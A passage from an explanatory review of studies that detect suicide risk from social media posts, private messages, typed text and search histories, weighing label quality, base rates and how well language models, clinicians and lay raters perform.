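The rows use different measures, so they don't form a ranking. The near-perfect score comes from the label that is least informative about the writer. Song and colleagues' program learned to tell r/SuicideWatch posts from r/teenagers posts. A person who wrote in r/SuicideWatch to comfort somebody else counted as suicidal, and a suicidal teenager who wrote in r/teenagers did not. Such supportive posts are common. Raters found no sign of personal risk in 32% of the r/SuicideWatch posts that Zheng and colleagues used and 37% of those in the challenge dataset, according to *Explainable Suicide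 Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (2026).

Song and colleagues also report an F1 above 0.99 on 1,605 posts with indirect suicidal language. A language model wrote the posts. All of them were labeled "suicidal", so a program that flagged every post would have scored a perfect 1.

Human raters read the text, but they don't all define the risk levels the same way. Zheng and colleagues' raters chose Attempt, the highest level, whenever a post mentioned a past attempt, even if the writer was no longer suicidal. A post from someone glad to have survived an attempt ten years ago would therefore be at that level. A post about hopelessness that never mentions suicide counts as Ideation in Krishnan and colleagues' scheme, but would count as Indicator, the lowest level, in *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025). For that paper, one faculty member and four undergraduates,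 all in computer science, labelled 2,499 posts using criteria that psychology experts had approved.

Raters who follow the same rules often agree. In *Protective Factor-Aware Dynamic Influence Learning for Suicide Risk Prediction on Social Media* (2025), their agreement (kappa) on the risk level was 0.84. They read the posts in the same way, but they could still have misjudged the writers. Even clinicians with full records did no better than chance at identifying the patients who had died by suicide, and they had more information than a rater who sees only one post.

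Krishnan and colleagues say that their labels are one psychiatrist's judgements of text, not measurements of suicide risk, and that a higher score means a program's ratings are closer to his, which "is not the same as being more correct". The psychiatrist also wrote the prompt that did so well, although he finished it before rating any posts. Two colleagues who applied his rules to 20 of the posts never differed from him by more than one level.

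*Before the Labels* (Garg, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in clinical records, which seem to offer more reliable labels. The paper examined a dataset of notes from 697 hospital stays in Boston. One annotator labelled the notes, and a physician checked 2.6% of them. Among the passages labelled as showing present suicidal thoughts, 27.8% contained wording about the past. The notes also leave out whatever a patient did not tell the clinician.

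Researchers saw years ago that labels based on text are weak. A standard early benchmark was the 2019 shared task at CLPsych, a workshop on language and clinical psychology, in which teams graded the suicide risk of Reddit users. The data, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) still uses, had four risk levels, from none to high, and crowdworkers assigned most of the labels based only on the posts.

In *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts* (2020), Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues asked 1,002 American Facebook users to complete a standard suicide questionnaire and, with permission, downloaded up to a year of their posts, 83,292 in all. They labeled users' risk from the questionnaire answers rather than from someone's reading of the posts, so the at-risk group could include people who never mentioned suicide online.

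The task was also much harder. A model that predicted suicide risk directly from posts had an AUC of about 0.62 to 0.63. A second model, which also learned to predict personality, loneliness, depression and other traits as intermediate steps, reached 0.70 to 0.75. Newer language models might improve on these old results, but the gap between 0.75 and the near-perfect scores on Reddit is probably due more to the labels than to the programs. Even a questionnaire records only what people are willing to admit. In this group, 36% reported at least a passive wish to be dead, far more than expected in the general population.

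None of these studies used later attempts or deaths as labels. Blum and colleagues cite earlier work on posts by people who had attempted suicide, but point out that such posts may contain open disclosures that a program can simply detect.

### Reading a group chat before it ends

Group chats are closer to how friends talk than forum posts are. Wang and colleagues sorted 13,312 chat segments into six categories: irrelevant, depressed mood, suicidal ideation, talk of methods or plans, attempts, and abuse or encouragement of suicide. Three psychology graduate students labelled an initial 300 segments, and three rounds of clarifying the guidelines raised their agreement (kappa) from 0.57 to 0.73.

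To label more conversations than people could manage, the researchers also had 17 language models vote and accepted a label if at least two-thirds agreed. They set aside the 36% of 11,189 conversations on which the models failed to agree. These included sarcasm and borderline cases, which a system in real use couldn't skip. Several of the voting models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, were also among the more than 40 models that the study tested. If the test included any of the voted labels, these models were scored partly against their own answers.

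With a few labelled examples in the prompt, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct had a macro F1 of 0.77, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.76 and GPT-5 0.72. When the researchers removed the conversation around the suspicious message, the scores fell to 0.71, 0.73 and 0.69. The loss was modest for these three models, although Wang and colleagues call context essential. Models still had trouble with jokes and venting. In a check of 469 mistakes by one Gemma model, 205 were harmless segments it had put in another category.

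A system meant to help during a conversation has to assess risk before the conversation ends, so the researchers tested eight models on only the first 30% of 600 conversations. They chose conversations that most models had labelled correctly when given the full text. Accuracy was between 47% and 59%, compared with 78% to 92% for the whole conversation. From these openings, the models recognized only 27% to 52% of the conversations about suicide attempts. The decisive messages often came late, after a long stretch of low mood, so a program that assesses a conversation only once, early on, would miss many of the most serious cases.

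### Predicting a disclosure that hasn't happened yet

Blum and colleagues tried to warn of risk even earlier. They used data from the forum of De Kindertelefoon, a Dutch youth helpline, where users aged 12 to 18 discuss their problems. They asked whether a user's posts and replies could predict whether the user would later write about suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

Two people labelled a sample of posts, and the fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B then labelled the rest of the forum. This identified 284 users who had written a suicidal post after at least one other post or reply, and 7,256 who had written no suicidal posts. For each of the 284, a separate program built from Dutch BERT models received only what the user had written before their first suicidal post. It flagged about 200 of them (71%), along with about 1,800 users who did not go on to write a suicidal post, which is a precision of 10%.

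That is clearly better than guessing, which had a precision of 4%, but part of the success may come from imperfect labels. LLaMA missed about 9% of suicidal posts in testing, and a missed post could stay in a user's history labeled as non-suicidal, so the program could "predict" something the user had already disclosed. The labels may also understate the program's accuracy, because some of the 1,800 may have been thinking about suicide without writing about it on the forum, and the study counted them as false alarms.

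## What private messages show before a suicidal crisis

The users of the Dutch youth forum wrote for strangers, and the only evidence that they had become suicidal was a later post. For a worried friend, private messages matter more. To learn what these reveal, researchers need the messages themselves and a separate source, such as an interview or a hospital admission, that shows when the writer was in danger. Few studies have both, because people are reluctant to hand over their texts and suicide attempts are rare enough that even a study with millions of messages may include only a few.

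### The two weeks before an attempt

For *Can Text Messages Identify Suicide Risk in Real Time?*, Glenn, Nobles and colleagues (2020) collected 189,478 text messages from 33 people who had attempted suicide. The participants gave dates for their attempts and for some periods of lower risk, such as a time when they had thought about suicide but not attempted it. The researchers compared each person's messages from the two weeks before an attempt with that person's messages from other periods.

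The program scored the texts using word lists. For example, "hate", "mad" and "annoyed" counted towards anger, and "happy" and "joyful" towards positive mood, according to UVA Today's *New Research Finds Text Messages Can Help Predict Suicide Attempts*. Other scores measured how much people wrote about themselves and how socially engaged they were. On average, none of these scores distinguished the weeks before an attempt from all the other periods. But as an attempt approached, anger rose and positive emotion fell more steeply than at other times.

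An average can hide a trend. Suppose angry words make up 2% of a woman's texts every day for two weeks, and in another two-week period they rise steadily from 1% to 3%. The average is 2% in both periods, even though she sounds much angrier by the end of the second period than at its start.

The result is promising, but it would be hard to use. The researchers knew when each attempt happened and counted back from it. A program on someone's phone has no such date, so it would have to check every fortnight for rising anger, and many people grow angrier over a fortnight during a divorce or a bad month at work. The dates also came from memory, and everyone in the study had survived. The study compared several scores in two ways, so one or two differences could be due to chance. Glenn told UVA Today that much more work was needed before anyone could use the findings in clinical practice.

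Later analyses looked for particular themes in attempt survivors' texts. *Perceived Burdensomeness and Thwarted Belongingness in Text Messages of Suicide Attempt Survivors* (Ladis, Seitov and colleagues, 2024) examined messages from 26 people for signs that they felt like a burden or felt they didn't belong. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no difference between the weeks before an attempt and periods of suicidal thoughts without one. HCPLive's *Sleep-Related Communication Differs By Mood in Patients with Suicide Attempt History* reports on 86,705 texts, also from 26 survivors. Talk about sleep differed between depressed and happier periods, but it did not distinguish the weeks before an attempt. It seems easier to tell from someone's texts that they are low than that they are about to attempt suicide.

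### Five adolescents before a hospital admission

*In their own words* describes the days before five adolescents, aged 14 to 18, entered hospital in a suicidal crisis. An app on their phones was recording what they typed. They came from a study of 223 adolescents, many of whom had a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Four had attempted suicide the day before admission, and the other had active suicidal thoughts.

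The researchers compared each adolescent's last ten days with their own average over the whole study, which lasted up to six months. Suicide-related language and negative messages both rose above average in four of the five adolescents. (In the paper's discussion section, the figure for suicide-related language is all five.) Suicide-related language rose most in the last five days, while the rise in negative messages was smaller and more spread out.

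The day before one girl entered hospital, her share of suicide-related entries was 11 times her average. Friends could still have missed the increase because her average was probably very low. In the larger study, a lexicon flagged about 0.4% of entries. If her usual share was similar, the increase would have brought it to about six of the 144 entries she typed on a typical day that week. Divided among several friends, that might be one or two messages each.

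Both signals also rose at times when no crisis followed within days, so a program that flagged every increase would have given false alarms even for these five. The paper doesn't chart the other adolescents in the study, so readers can't tell from it how often a similar rise occurs without a crisis.

The five also shared no common pattern in how much they typed. One had been in the study for only ten days. Of the other four, two typed more per day in the last ten days than over the last month, and two typed less. The boy whose suicide-related language did not clearly rise typed the most, about 272 entries a day, so a friend or a program watching for silence would have had no reason to worry about him.

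Two clinicians also read the last ten days of each adolescent's messages for events that might have raised the risk. They found quarrels with friends and relatives, trouble at school, online bullying and drug use. A program that sorted messages by topic often picked up talk of drugs and psychiatric treatment, which have distinctive vocabularies, but it largely missed the quarrels, because people can argue at length without using a word that means "argument". A program that scores one message at a time also has trouble with thoughts split across messages. If someone types that they went to school and then, separately, that they hated it, the program scores the first message as neutral and can't connect the second to school.

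This comparison somewhat overstates how well the clinicians did. They read text that the researchers had selected because it came just before a hospital admission, so hindsight bias may have shaped which details they noticed. They did not review the earlier weeks in the same way, so the study can't show how often these adolescents quarrelled with someone and no crisis followed.

The clinicians thought that three of the five had sometimes used suicidal language to shock people or get their attention. All three ended up in hospital, two of them after an attempt. It is safer for friends to take a message seriously even if they suspect it is meant to get attention. Many of the five were also supporting friends in trouble, and the clinicians thought a friend's behaviour had worsened the mental state of two of them.

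### Words on the screen and thoughts in the moment

Most suicidal thoughts never lead to a hospital admission. In *Smartphone-based text obtained via passive sensing*, Ammerman, Kleiman and colleagues (2025) instead asked people about their thoughts during daily life. The participants were 79 American adults who had had active suicidal thoughts or shown suicidal behaviour in the past month. For 28 days they received six short surveys a day, while an app took a screenshot every five seconds when their phone was in use, producing about 7.5 million screenshots.

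This is passive sensing, which means collecting data from a phone in the background without asking the user questions. Software turned the screenshots into text and searched it for 276 words and phrases from a list developed for a crisis chat service. The screenshots captured what people read as well as what they typed, so they included messages from friends, but the analysis did not distinguish those messages from song lyrics or news stories.

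Ammerman and colleagues divided the list into seven themes and tested whether each was associated with reports of suicidal thoughts or planning. They compared each person's level with other people's and with that person's own usual level, as in the example of Nora and Sam.

| Theme of the words | People with more of them than others | Times when a person had more than usual |
|---|---|---|
| **Suicidal thoughts** | More likely to report passive and active ideation; passive ideation more severe | More likely to report planning |
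| **General distress** | More likely to report active ideation | More likely to report planning; less likely to report passive ideation, but ideation of either kind more severe when present |
| **Hopelessness** | More likely to report passive ideation | No clear link |
| **Sleep problems** | No clear link | Planning more severe |
| **Suicide methods** | No clear link | Less likely to report active ideation |
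| **Alcohol and drugs** | No clear link | No clear link |
| **Seeking help** | No clear link | No clear link |

The link between suicidal words and planning is the most interesting result, because it concerns a change within one person and planning is a serious warning sign. But it is one of 84 results, which cover seven themes, three outcomes and two comparisons, with separate tests for presence and severity. Twelve were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about four at the usual threshold. Two of the 12 were in the opposite direction to the one expected. Simpler tests that didn't separate the two kinds of comparison showed small links with ideation and none with planning.

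Words on the list of methods appeared in 46% of all ten-minute periods of phone use, because many of them are everyday words with innocent meanings. This probably explains one of the odd results. Ammerman and colleagues offer this explanation, but also suggest that talking about methods may relieve distress.

The study's own surveys may have caused another problem. They asked participants about wanting to die, and anyone who reported suicidal thoughts then received a message with crisis resources. If the app took screenshots of these surveys and messages, the program would have found suicidal words around the time participants reported suicidal thoughts because the study had put those words on the screen. The article doesn't describe removing such screenshots.

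Still, there is a good argument for passive sensing. Participants answered about 69% of the surveys, and people may be least likely to answer when they are in crisis. For the five adolescents who entered hospital, survey answers were available for only 33% of the days leading up to it, while typed text was available for 96%.

### How often a flagged message is a disclosure

*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of private typing, and it gives the most reason for caution about what suicidal language usually means. It analysed more than six million entries by adolescents aged 13 to 18, recorded with the same phone app. One of its two main groups consisted of participants in the larger study from which the five hospital cases came, so the two papers are not independent.

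The researchers wrote a lexicon for the way adolescents type and tested it on entries from 22 of the participants. Trained staff read all 171,468 entries and found 749 about suicide, including jokes. That is a base rate of 0.44%, even though these adolescents were at high risk.

| | Lexicon | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide-related entries it caught (recall) | 86% | 86% |
| Flagged entries that were suicide-related (precision) | 57% | 36% |

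These figures imply that the lexicon wrongly flagged about 0.3% of the entries that weren't about suicide, and GPT-4o mini about 0.7%. Because entries about suicide were so rare, that small difference was enough to lower precision from 57% for the lexicon to 36% for GPT-4o mini. Among 30 younger children and adolescents, aged 8 to 16, only 0.06% of entries were about suicide, and the lexicon's F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.40.

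The comparison slightly favored the lexicon, because Bloom and colleagues had refined it on 12,000 other entries from one of the same groups, while GPT-4o mini got a prompt with eight examples. GPT-4o mini is also a small, inexpensive model from 2024.

An entry about suicide can be a joke, a song title or worry about a friend, so staff read all 8,247 entries that the lexicon had flagged in one of the groups and classified those about suicide. An estimated 20.2% were jokes or exaggeration, such as an outburst about a missed bus. Only 14.5% were what the study calls authentic, current and first-person, meaning the writer seemed serious and was describing their own active suicidal thoughts, suicidal behaviour or search for help at about that time. Passive wishes to be dead did not count on their own.

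Putting the figures together shows what someone would receive from a program that forwarded every flag:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Entries typed | 100,000 |
| About suicide in any way (0.44%) | 440 |
| Of those, flagged by the lexicon (86%) | about 380 |
| All flags, right and wrong (380 ÷ 0.57) | about 660 |
| Authentic, current statements (14.5% of 380) | about 55 |

About one flag in 12 is an authentic, current statement by someone who is suicidal. The adolescents in the group whose flags the staff read typed an average of about 10,000 entries each over up to six months, so ten of them would type about 100,000. That works out to roughly two or three flags a week per adolescent, and about one authentic statement a month.

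The calculation combines figures from different groups, and the 14.5% is an average across adolescents who varied widely. The 22 people in the test also included those with the most severe suicidal thoughts in the second group, so most participants would produce fewer flags. But the ratio is similar across all 8,247 flags that the staff checked. Of these, 53% were about suicide, and 14.5% of 53% is about one in 13.

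Of the other 11 flags, about five have nothing to do with suicide and one or two are jokes. The rest include passive thoughts of death, accounts of a past attempt and messages about someone else in danger. A friend who received one of these would often have good reason to reply with a question.

Bloom and colleagues tested whether a language model, GPT-4o mini, could sort the flags. They gave it each flagged entry along with up to 100 others that the adolescent had typed within an hour of it, and asked whether the flagged entry was authentic, current and first-person. The model found 65% of the entries that staff had put in that category, and 34% of its positive answers were right. In the example, it would reduce the 660 flags to about 105, and about 36 of those would be authentic, or one in three instead of one in 12. However, the model would miss 19 of the 55 authentic statements.

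### Jokes, and messages that support a friend

Bloom and colleagues also compared the language of adolescents with and without a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The odds that the lexicon would flag an entry were about a third higher for those with such a history. For statements that staff judged authentic and current, the odds were 3.3 times as high, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 6.6, so the staff's reading added a lot of information beyond the lexicon's flags. Of the 99 adolescents with such a history, 31 had typed something about their own suicidal behaviour, compared with one of the 41 others.

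Jokes about suicide were about equally common in both groups (odds ratio 0.98, margin 0.6 to 1.6). On this evidence, a joke is not a good sign of either danger or safety. The young man in the study by Owens and colleagues who smiled as he told his friend he was going to kill himself could easily have been mistaken for someone joking. Bloom's staff, who had only the typed words, may have made the same mistake with some of the adolescents.

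Messages that offered support to someone else were about three times as common among adolescents with a history. This agrees with what the clinicians noticed in the five hospital cases. The friend who is best at talking others through a crisis may also need someone to ask how they are doing.

These are comparisons between people, mostly based on events before the study. Bloom and colleagues say it is still unknown which kinds of suicide-related language, if any, predict short-term danger.

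### The other half of the conversation

The phone app in these studies recorded only what the phone's owner typed, so a reader may not be able to tell whether "please don't" answers a threat or a harmless offer. *Triaging Casual From Critical* (Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues, 2026) used both sides of private Instagram conversations donated by 151 people aged 13 to 21 in the United States. Other researchers had already searched these conversations for talk of self-harm or suicide and divided them into 2,019 shorter exchanges.

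A small transformer model, DistilBERT, separated messages about self-harm or suicide from other messages with 99% accuracy. It was less accurate at deciding whether such a message was about the writer, was about somebody else, or was an exaggeration. It was right 89% of the time when given single messages and 91% when also given the surrounding exchange, typically 15 to 20 messages.

Most of that gain came from messages about other people.

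| Share of each kind that the model identified | Single message | Whole exchange |
|---|---|---|
| About the writer | 73% | 79% |
| About somebody else | 78% | 95% |
| Exaggeration | 97% | 94% |

Even when given the whole exchange, the model missed about a fifth of the personal disclosures. Qadir and colleagues list 83 errors by type. By far the most common, with 39 cases, was classifying a personal disclosure as an exaggeration. Worried friends describe making the same mistake.

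The replies often corrected the model's mistakes. In one exchange, the model first classified a statement about wanting to die as exaggeration, then changed its answer when it was given a reply pleading with the writer not to do it. In another, laughter in the replies showed that an apparent injury was part of a game. So context helped partly because the other person in the chat had already understood. If a friend laughs off a serious message, the model could take the laughter as evidence that the message was a joke. Nobody has tested how well it does on those conversations, where a friend would most need help.

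The percentages warrant caution because the researchers enlarged the dataset with reworded copies of the conversations. If copies of one conversation ended up in both the training and the test data, the scores would be too high. The paper also gives the numbers of personal disclosures and exaggerations in two places, with the figures swapped. The labels record how researchers interpreted the messages and include no later information about the writers.

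### What people type when nobody else is there

Even a friend who reads every message carefully sees only part of what a person types. In the study by Bloom and colleagues, about 12% of the flagged entries were in apps not mainly for talking to people, such as search engines, notes and video sites. The rest were spread over many conversations and posts, and no single friend would have seen them all.

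Timing makes warning signs easier to miss. The share of entries that the lexicon flagged was highest between midnight and 6 a.m., when most friends are asleep. The adolescents typed more than a quarter of all their entries during those hours. A friend may not see a message sent at 3 a.m. until breakfast, as one of thirty, and the sender may be cheerful again by then. Breakfast is still a good time for the friend to ask how the night was.

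Search histories are the most private of these records. In *Internet Search Activity of Young People With Mood Disorders*, Moon, Van Meter and colleagues (2021) examined three months of Google searches that 43 people aged 15 to 30 had made before they went into hospital for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. According to the summary in *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis*, 27 of the 43 had made searches related to suicide, and 33 had searched for help, such as how to find mental health care. Since most had looked for help, search engines may have an opportunity to direct people to it. But 16 of the 43 had made no suicide-related searches, and the study had no comparison group to show how common such searches are among other people of that age.

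Areán, Pratap and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived Utility and Characterization of Personal Google Search Histories*, tested whether people's Google searches change before a suicide attempt. They approached people who had been in hospital or an emergency department and had attempted suicide at some point. Of the 62 who agreed to an interview, 26 were willing and able to share their search history. These histories contained 349,922 searches and covered 30 attempts with reliable dates. The researchers compared each person's searches in the last 7, 15, 30 and 60 days before an attempt with that person's usual searches.

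The content or pattern of searches changed noticeably before some of the 30 attempts, but not most. The most common change, found before nine attempts, was in how much or when the person searched. Searches related to suicide methods, or with angry content, were unusual before seven. Checking several features over four time windows for each attempt would turn up some of these changes by chance.

The direction of change also varied. In a later account of the pilot, *Study Design and Lessons Learned From Using Google Takeout Donations*, Comtois, Smythe and colleagues (2026) say that some people searched more and more, then stopped completely a day before the attempt, while others kept searching more until the attempt. A single rule for everyone would miss one group or the other. A program that learned each person's own pattern would need data from an earlier crisis, which doesn't exist for a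 first attempt.

Areán and colleagues asked their participants, all of whom had attempted suicide, how they would feel about a company using search data to prevent suicide. About two-thirds (40 of 59) found it acceptable if the response was gentle, such as putting them in touch with a friend, relative or counsellor. They worried about mistakes, privacy and responses that went too far. Their views deserve particular weight because of their experience, but people who refused to be interviewed may have liked the idea less.

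### Following people forward

Nearly all of these studies either examine messages sent before a known crisis or compare messages with suicidal thoughts reported at about the same time. To test whether messages can give advance warning, researchers would have to fix a program's rules, then collect new messages and record who later attempts suicide.

Comtois and colleagues describe how hard it is to gather this kind of data. They set out to recruit 1,000 American adults with current suicidal thoughts, obtain their Google searches and survey them every two weeks for a year. Their enrolment system recorded 15,120 entries, but only 485 people were eligible for the year of follow-up. Nearly two-thirds dropped out or refused along the way. Of the 3,277 people who reached the search data step, 446 had trouble downloading their data and 252 had too little. The team also identified 489 fraudulent entries.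 Follow-up ended in February 2025, and the paper describes how the study worked but reports no results on prediction.

The sample size matters because attempts are rare even in such a group. Suppose one in ten of the 485 attempted suicide during the year (an invented figure), or about 48 people. If searches changed noticeably before a quarter of those attempts, the researchers would have only about a dozen cases to learn warning signs from. *Promises and Pitfalls of Internet Search Data in Mental Health* notes that studies of individuals' searches are scarce compared with studies of whole populations, which can relate search trends to suicide rates but can't provide information about a particular person.

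None of the studies of private messages or searches described here had deaths as an outcome. People who have died can't tell researchers when their bad weeks were or agree to share their phones. The closest work that Comtois and colleagues cite used public social media profiles of US military personnel, and found that posts by those who died by suicide followed different sequences from posts by those who died of other causes. Patterns found in the texts of people who survived may not appear in the messages of people who die by suicide.

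Some crises may leave no trace in text, so even a better program couldn't detect them there. The person may not write about suicide, may not write to anyone, or may go from calm to danger within an hour, as many of the Innsbruck patients described.

Where there is text, current language models would probably do better than GPT-4o mini, particularly at following a quarrel over thirty messages or telling an exaggeration from a disclosure. But researchers have to test that on real private conversations, which are hard to share. Bloom and colleagues removed names, phone numbers and addresses from their data but still judged that the raw text could identify someone, so they published the lexicon and their code without the messages.

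## How accurate people and models are, and what rarity does to both

Bloom and colleagues report that their lexicon caught 86% of the entries that trained staff had identified, by reading, as being about suicide. This score can't show whether a program detects anything that people miss. To test that, researchers have to give people and a program the same material and check both against an answer that neither supplied. Few studies have done this. Most check programs against the opinion of other readers, so it matters what each study counted as the right answer.

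### Strangers' posts

In *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*, Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018) had four specialists in suicide risk assessment, lay people paid through a crowdsourcing site, and a program assess the same 245 users of r/SuicideWatch. Each user's posts got a rating on a four-level scale from no risk to severe risk, and the specialists' consensus counted as the right answer.

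The lay workers had a macro F1 of 0.50 and the best program had 0.46. Two of the specialists followed detailed instructions and scored 0.84 as a pair, while the two who relied on their own training scored 0.72. But both pairs had helped set the answers they were scored against, which inflates their scores.

When the lay workers were wrong, they mostly overestimated the risk. They gave the highest rating to 34 of the 44 users whom the specialists considered at severe risk, and rated only two of the 44 at low or no risk. But they gave the highest rating to 96 users in all, so the specialists agreed with only about a third of their most serious warnings. The friends and relatives whom Owens and colleagues interviewed had tended to explain danger away. Unlike them, the lay workers had been told to look for risk and couldn't lose a friendship by finding it. They also didn't see reassuring behaviour,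 such as the person laughing at work the next day.

The program had learned from the crowd's ratings of 620 other users, so it may also have picked up some of the crowd's caution. Lao, Lane and Suominen (2022) later used the same data in *Analyzing Suicide Risk From Linguistic Features in Social Media* for the simpler task of separating users at any risk from those at none, and their programs reached an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.68.

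Shing and colleagues also tested a program on a task closer to what friends face. It read only what people had posted in forums unrelated to mental health in the day to week before their first post in r/SuicideWatch, and had to tell them apart from users who never posted about mental health. Its F1 score was about 0.66, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The program was scored on whether someone went on to post in r/SuicideWatch, which people also do when they are worried about somebody else. No human readers attempted this task, so nobody knows whether they would have done better.

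### Language models against professionals and lay people

Newer studies compare people with large language models, though the models were often already old when the results came out. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real chat histories from krisenchat, a German crisis service for young people. Four of the service's counsellors checked each history for 16 risk factors, such as hopelessness, a recent loss or a suicide plan, and the majority view counted as right. A small open model, Mixtral-8x7B, filled in the same checklist.

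Even with examples in its prompt, the model correctly classified only 31% of the histories that the counsellors had placed at very high risk. Without examples, it correctly classified 6% of them, and it put about half of all histories above low risk into the low-risk group. In one case, its output mentioned the writer's suicide plan but still described the writer as having no current suicidal ideation.

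But for each question, the model received only the five passages that software ranked as most relevant, although the typical person at very high risk had written 370 messages. It therefore lost one of the main advantages a program could have, the ability to read everything. A current model could read the full history, so these results are weak evidence of what is possible now.

*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026) reviews four comparisons of chatbots with clinical benchmarks and concludes that chatbots do reasonably well when risk is very high or very low but fail in between. One study it describes, about veterans, doesn't fit that conclusion. ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini rated risk lower than mental health professionals did for the veterans in most acute danger, and higher for those in least danger. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran,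 which would catch every emergency but wouldn't help a doctor decide whom to admit.

Language models have done better at judging how to reply to a suicidal person. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) gave three models a standard test with 24 invented scenarios. The score measures how far ratings of possible replies differ from those of expert suicidologists, so lower is better. According to *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, better than trained mental health professionals. ChatGPT-4o scored 45.7, about the same as counsellors with a master's degree, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.5, about the same as untrained school staff. All three rated replies as more appropriate than the experts did. The scenarios make clear that the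 person is suicidal, which friends often miss, so the test measures only how well someone recognises a good reply.

Models' risk ratings can be compared with those of the people who were at risk, as well as with clinicians' ratings. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) asked 52 adults about a past period of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and had them rate the danger they had been in. GPT-4 chose the same level in 80% of cases and Claude 3 Sonnet in 78%. However, the models read case descriptions that the researchers had written with GPT-4's help, which were clearer than what a friend would see in a group chat. The published example mentions suicidal thoughts in its second sentence.

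In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians read conversations in which a program simulated a person at a risk level the researchers had chosen, then rated the risk themselves. Their ratings matched the chosen level in 149 of 208 cases (72%), and 53 of the 59 incorrect ratings were too low. The clinicians may have overlooked danger, or the program may have made the risk too subtle.

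### When the answer is a later attempt

Unlike these comparisons, *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) followed people to see what happened next. It studied 1,818 adults who came to a Boston emergency department in psychiatric distress. Before each patient left, a clinician rated the chance that the patient would attempt suicide. The patient also answered questions on a tablet for about 25 minutes, and an algorithm calculated a score from earlier medical records. The study tested how well each of these predicted a suicide attempt in the next one or six months, using follow-up surveys or later records to identify attempts. About 13% of patients attempted suicide within one month and 22% within six.

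| Source of the prediction | AUC for one month | AUC for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Medical records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Patient's own answers | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Patient's answers and records | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

At one month, the margins of error are too wide to rank the sources with confidence, but at six months the patients' answers clearly did better than the clinicians. Combined with the records, twenty of the questionnaire's questions predicted attempts in the next month as well as the full set did.

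The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians. They rated the chance of an attempt if the patient went untreated, and then they or their colleagues treated many of the patients. If admitting a patient to hospital prevented an attempt, the study counted the clinician's correct warning as a false alarm. The patients' answers may also have had an advantage, because someone who reports suicidal thoughts on a tablet may be more willing to report an attempt in a later survey. About 40% of the patients didn't complete the one-month survey.

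Other comparisons have similar problems. *Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks* (2014) compared a program with clinicians' risk checklists at an Australian health service. The checklists were mainly meant to document, for legal reasons, that someone had considered suicide risk, so they may poorly reflect what the clinicians thought.

### What a program can do and what a friend can do

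A program with access to all of someone's conversations could consider a remark to one friend about being a burden alongside three unanswered messages from another. It could also compare this week's messages with last spring's and read what the person types at 3 a.m. But hardly anyone has given a program that access, and the krisenchat study shows that software does not necessarily use the access it has.

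Friends know things that don't appear in messages. They know that someone always jokes like that, or has stopped joking. They can hear that a voice is flat, and they may remember that Saturday is the anniversary of a death. Even strangers can notice things that software misses. The clinicians in *In their own words*, for example, noticed quarrels that a topic-sorting program had largely overlooked.

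Above all, a friend can ask. The Boston results are good evidence for asking, because what patients said about themselves predicted attempts better than their medical history did. A computer can ask too. Nock and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients told a computer sensitive things they had kept from clinicians.

None of these studies gave the same messages to a program and to the writer's friends. The human readers were professionals or strangers, so the results can't show whether a program would do better than the people who know the writer best.

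### How well prediction works overall

Suicide prediction was weak long before anyone tried it on messages. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), by Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, reviewed 50 years of research. Ophir and colleagues describe five decades of predictions as only marginally better than chance, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.58.

Structured questions do better than that, but it is hard to say how much better. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale is one of the most widely used questionnaires about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. In *Prediction of fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts*, Daray, Grendas and colleagues (2025) combined 27 studies that gave people this questionnaire and then followed them over time. The odds of a later non-fatal attempt were 2.78 times as high for people who had reported a past attempt (confidence interval 1.82 to 4.24). Each extra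 point on the scale's five-point rating of suicidal ideation raised the odds by 46%.

An odds ratio of 2.78 is a real difference, but it is too small to reliably identify who will attempt suicide. If 10 in 100 patients with no past attempt go on to attempt suicide, the ratio implies about 24 in 100 among those with a past attempt, so about three-quarters of them would not. Daray and colleagues didn't calculate an overall sensitivity or specificity because the studies followed people for very different lengths of time. Only two studies looked at deaths, too few to combine.

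Machine learning on health records seemed much more promising. Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin (2017) trained a program on the records of 5,167 adults who had a code for self-injury. Experts had judged that 3,250 had attempted suicide and that the rest had hurt themselves by accident, without wanting to die, or for reasons the records left unclear. Spittal, Guo and colleagues list the program's sensitivity as 98%, specificity as 58% and precision as 80% in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025).

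The 80% precision is high partly because 63% of the people in the data had attempted suicide. A program that flagged everyone would have had a precision of 63%. If only 0.6% of a population attempted suicide, a program with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a precision of about 1.4%.

Spittal and colleagues combined 53 studies of such programs, covering 35 million records. Most used health, insurance or registry data rather than private messages, but the outcomes were deaths or hospital-treated self-harm, which most studies of messages lack. A cohort study looks at who in a whole group later came to harm. A case-control study compares people who came to harm with others picked for the comparison, which tends to make a program look better.

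| Outcome and type of study | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
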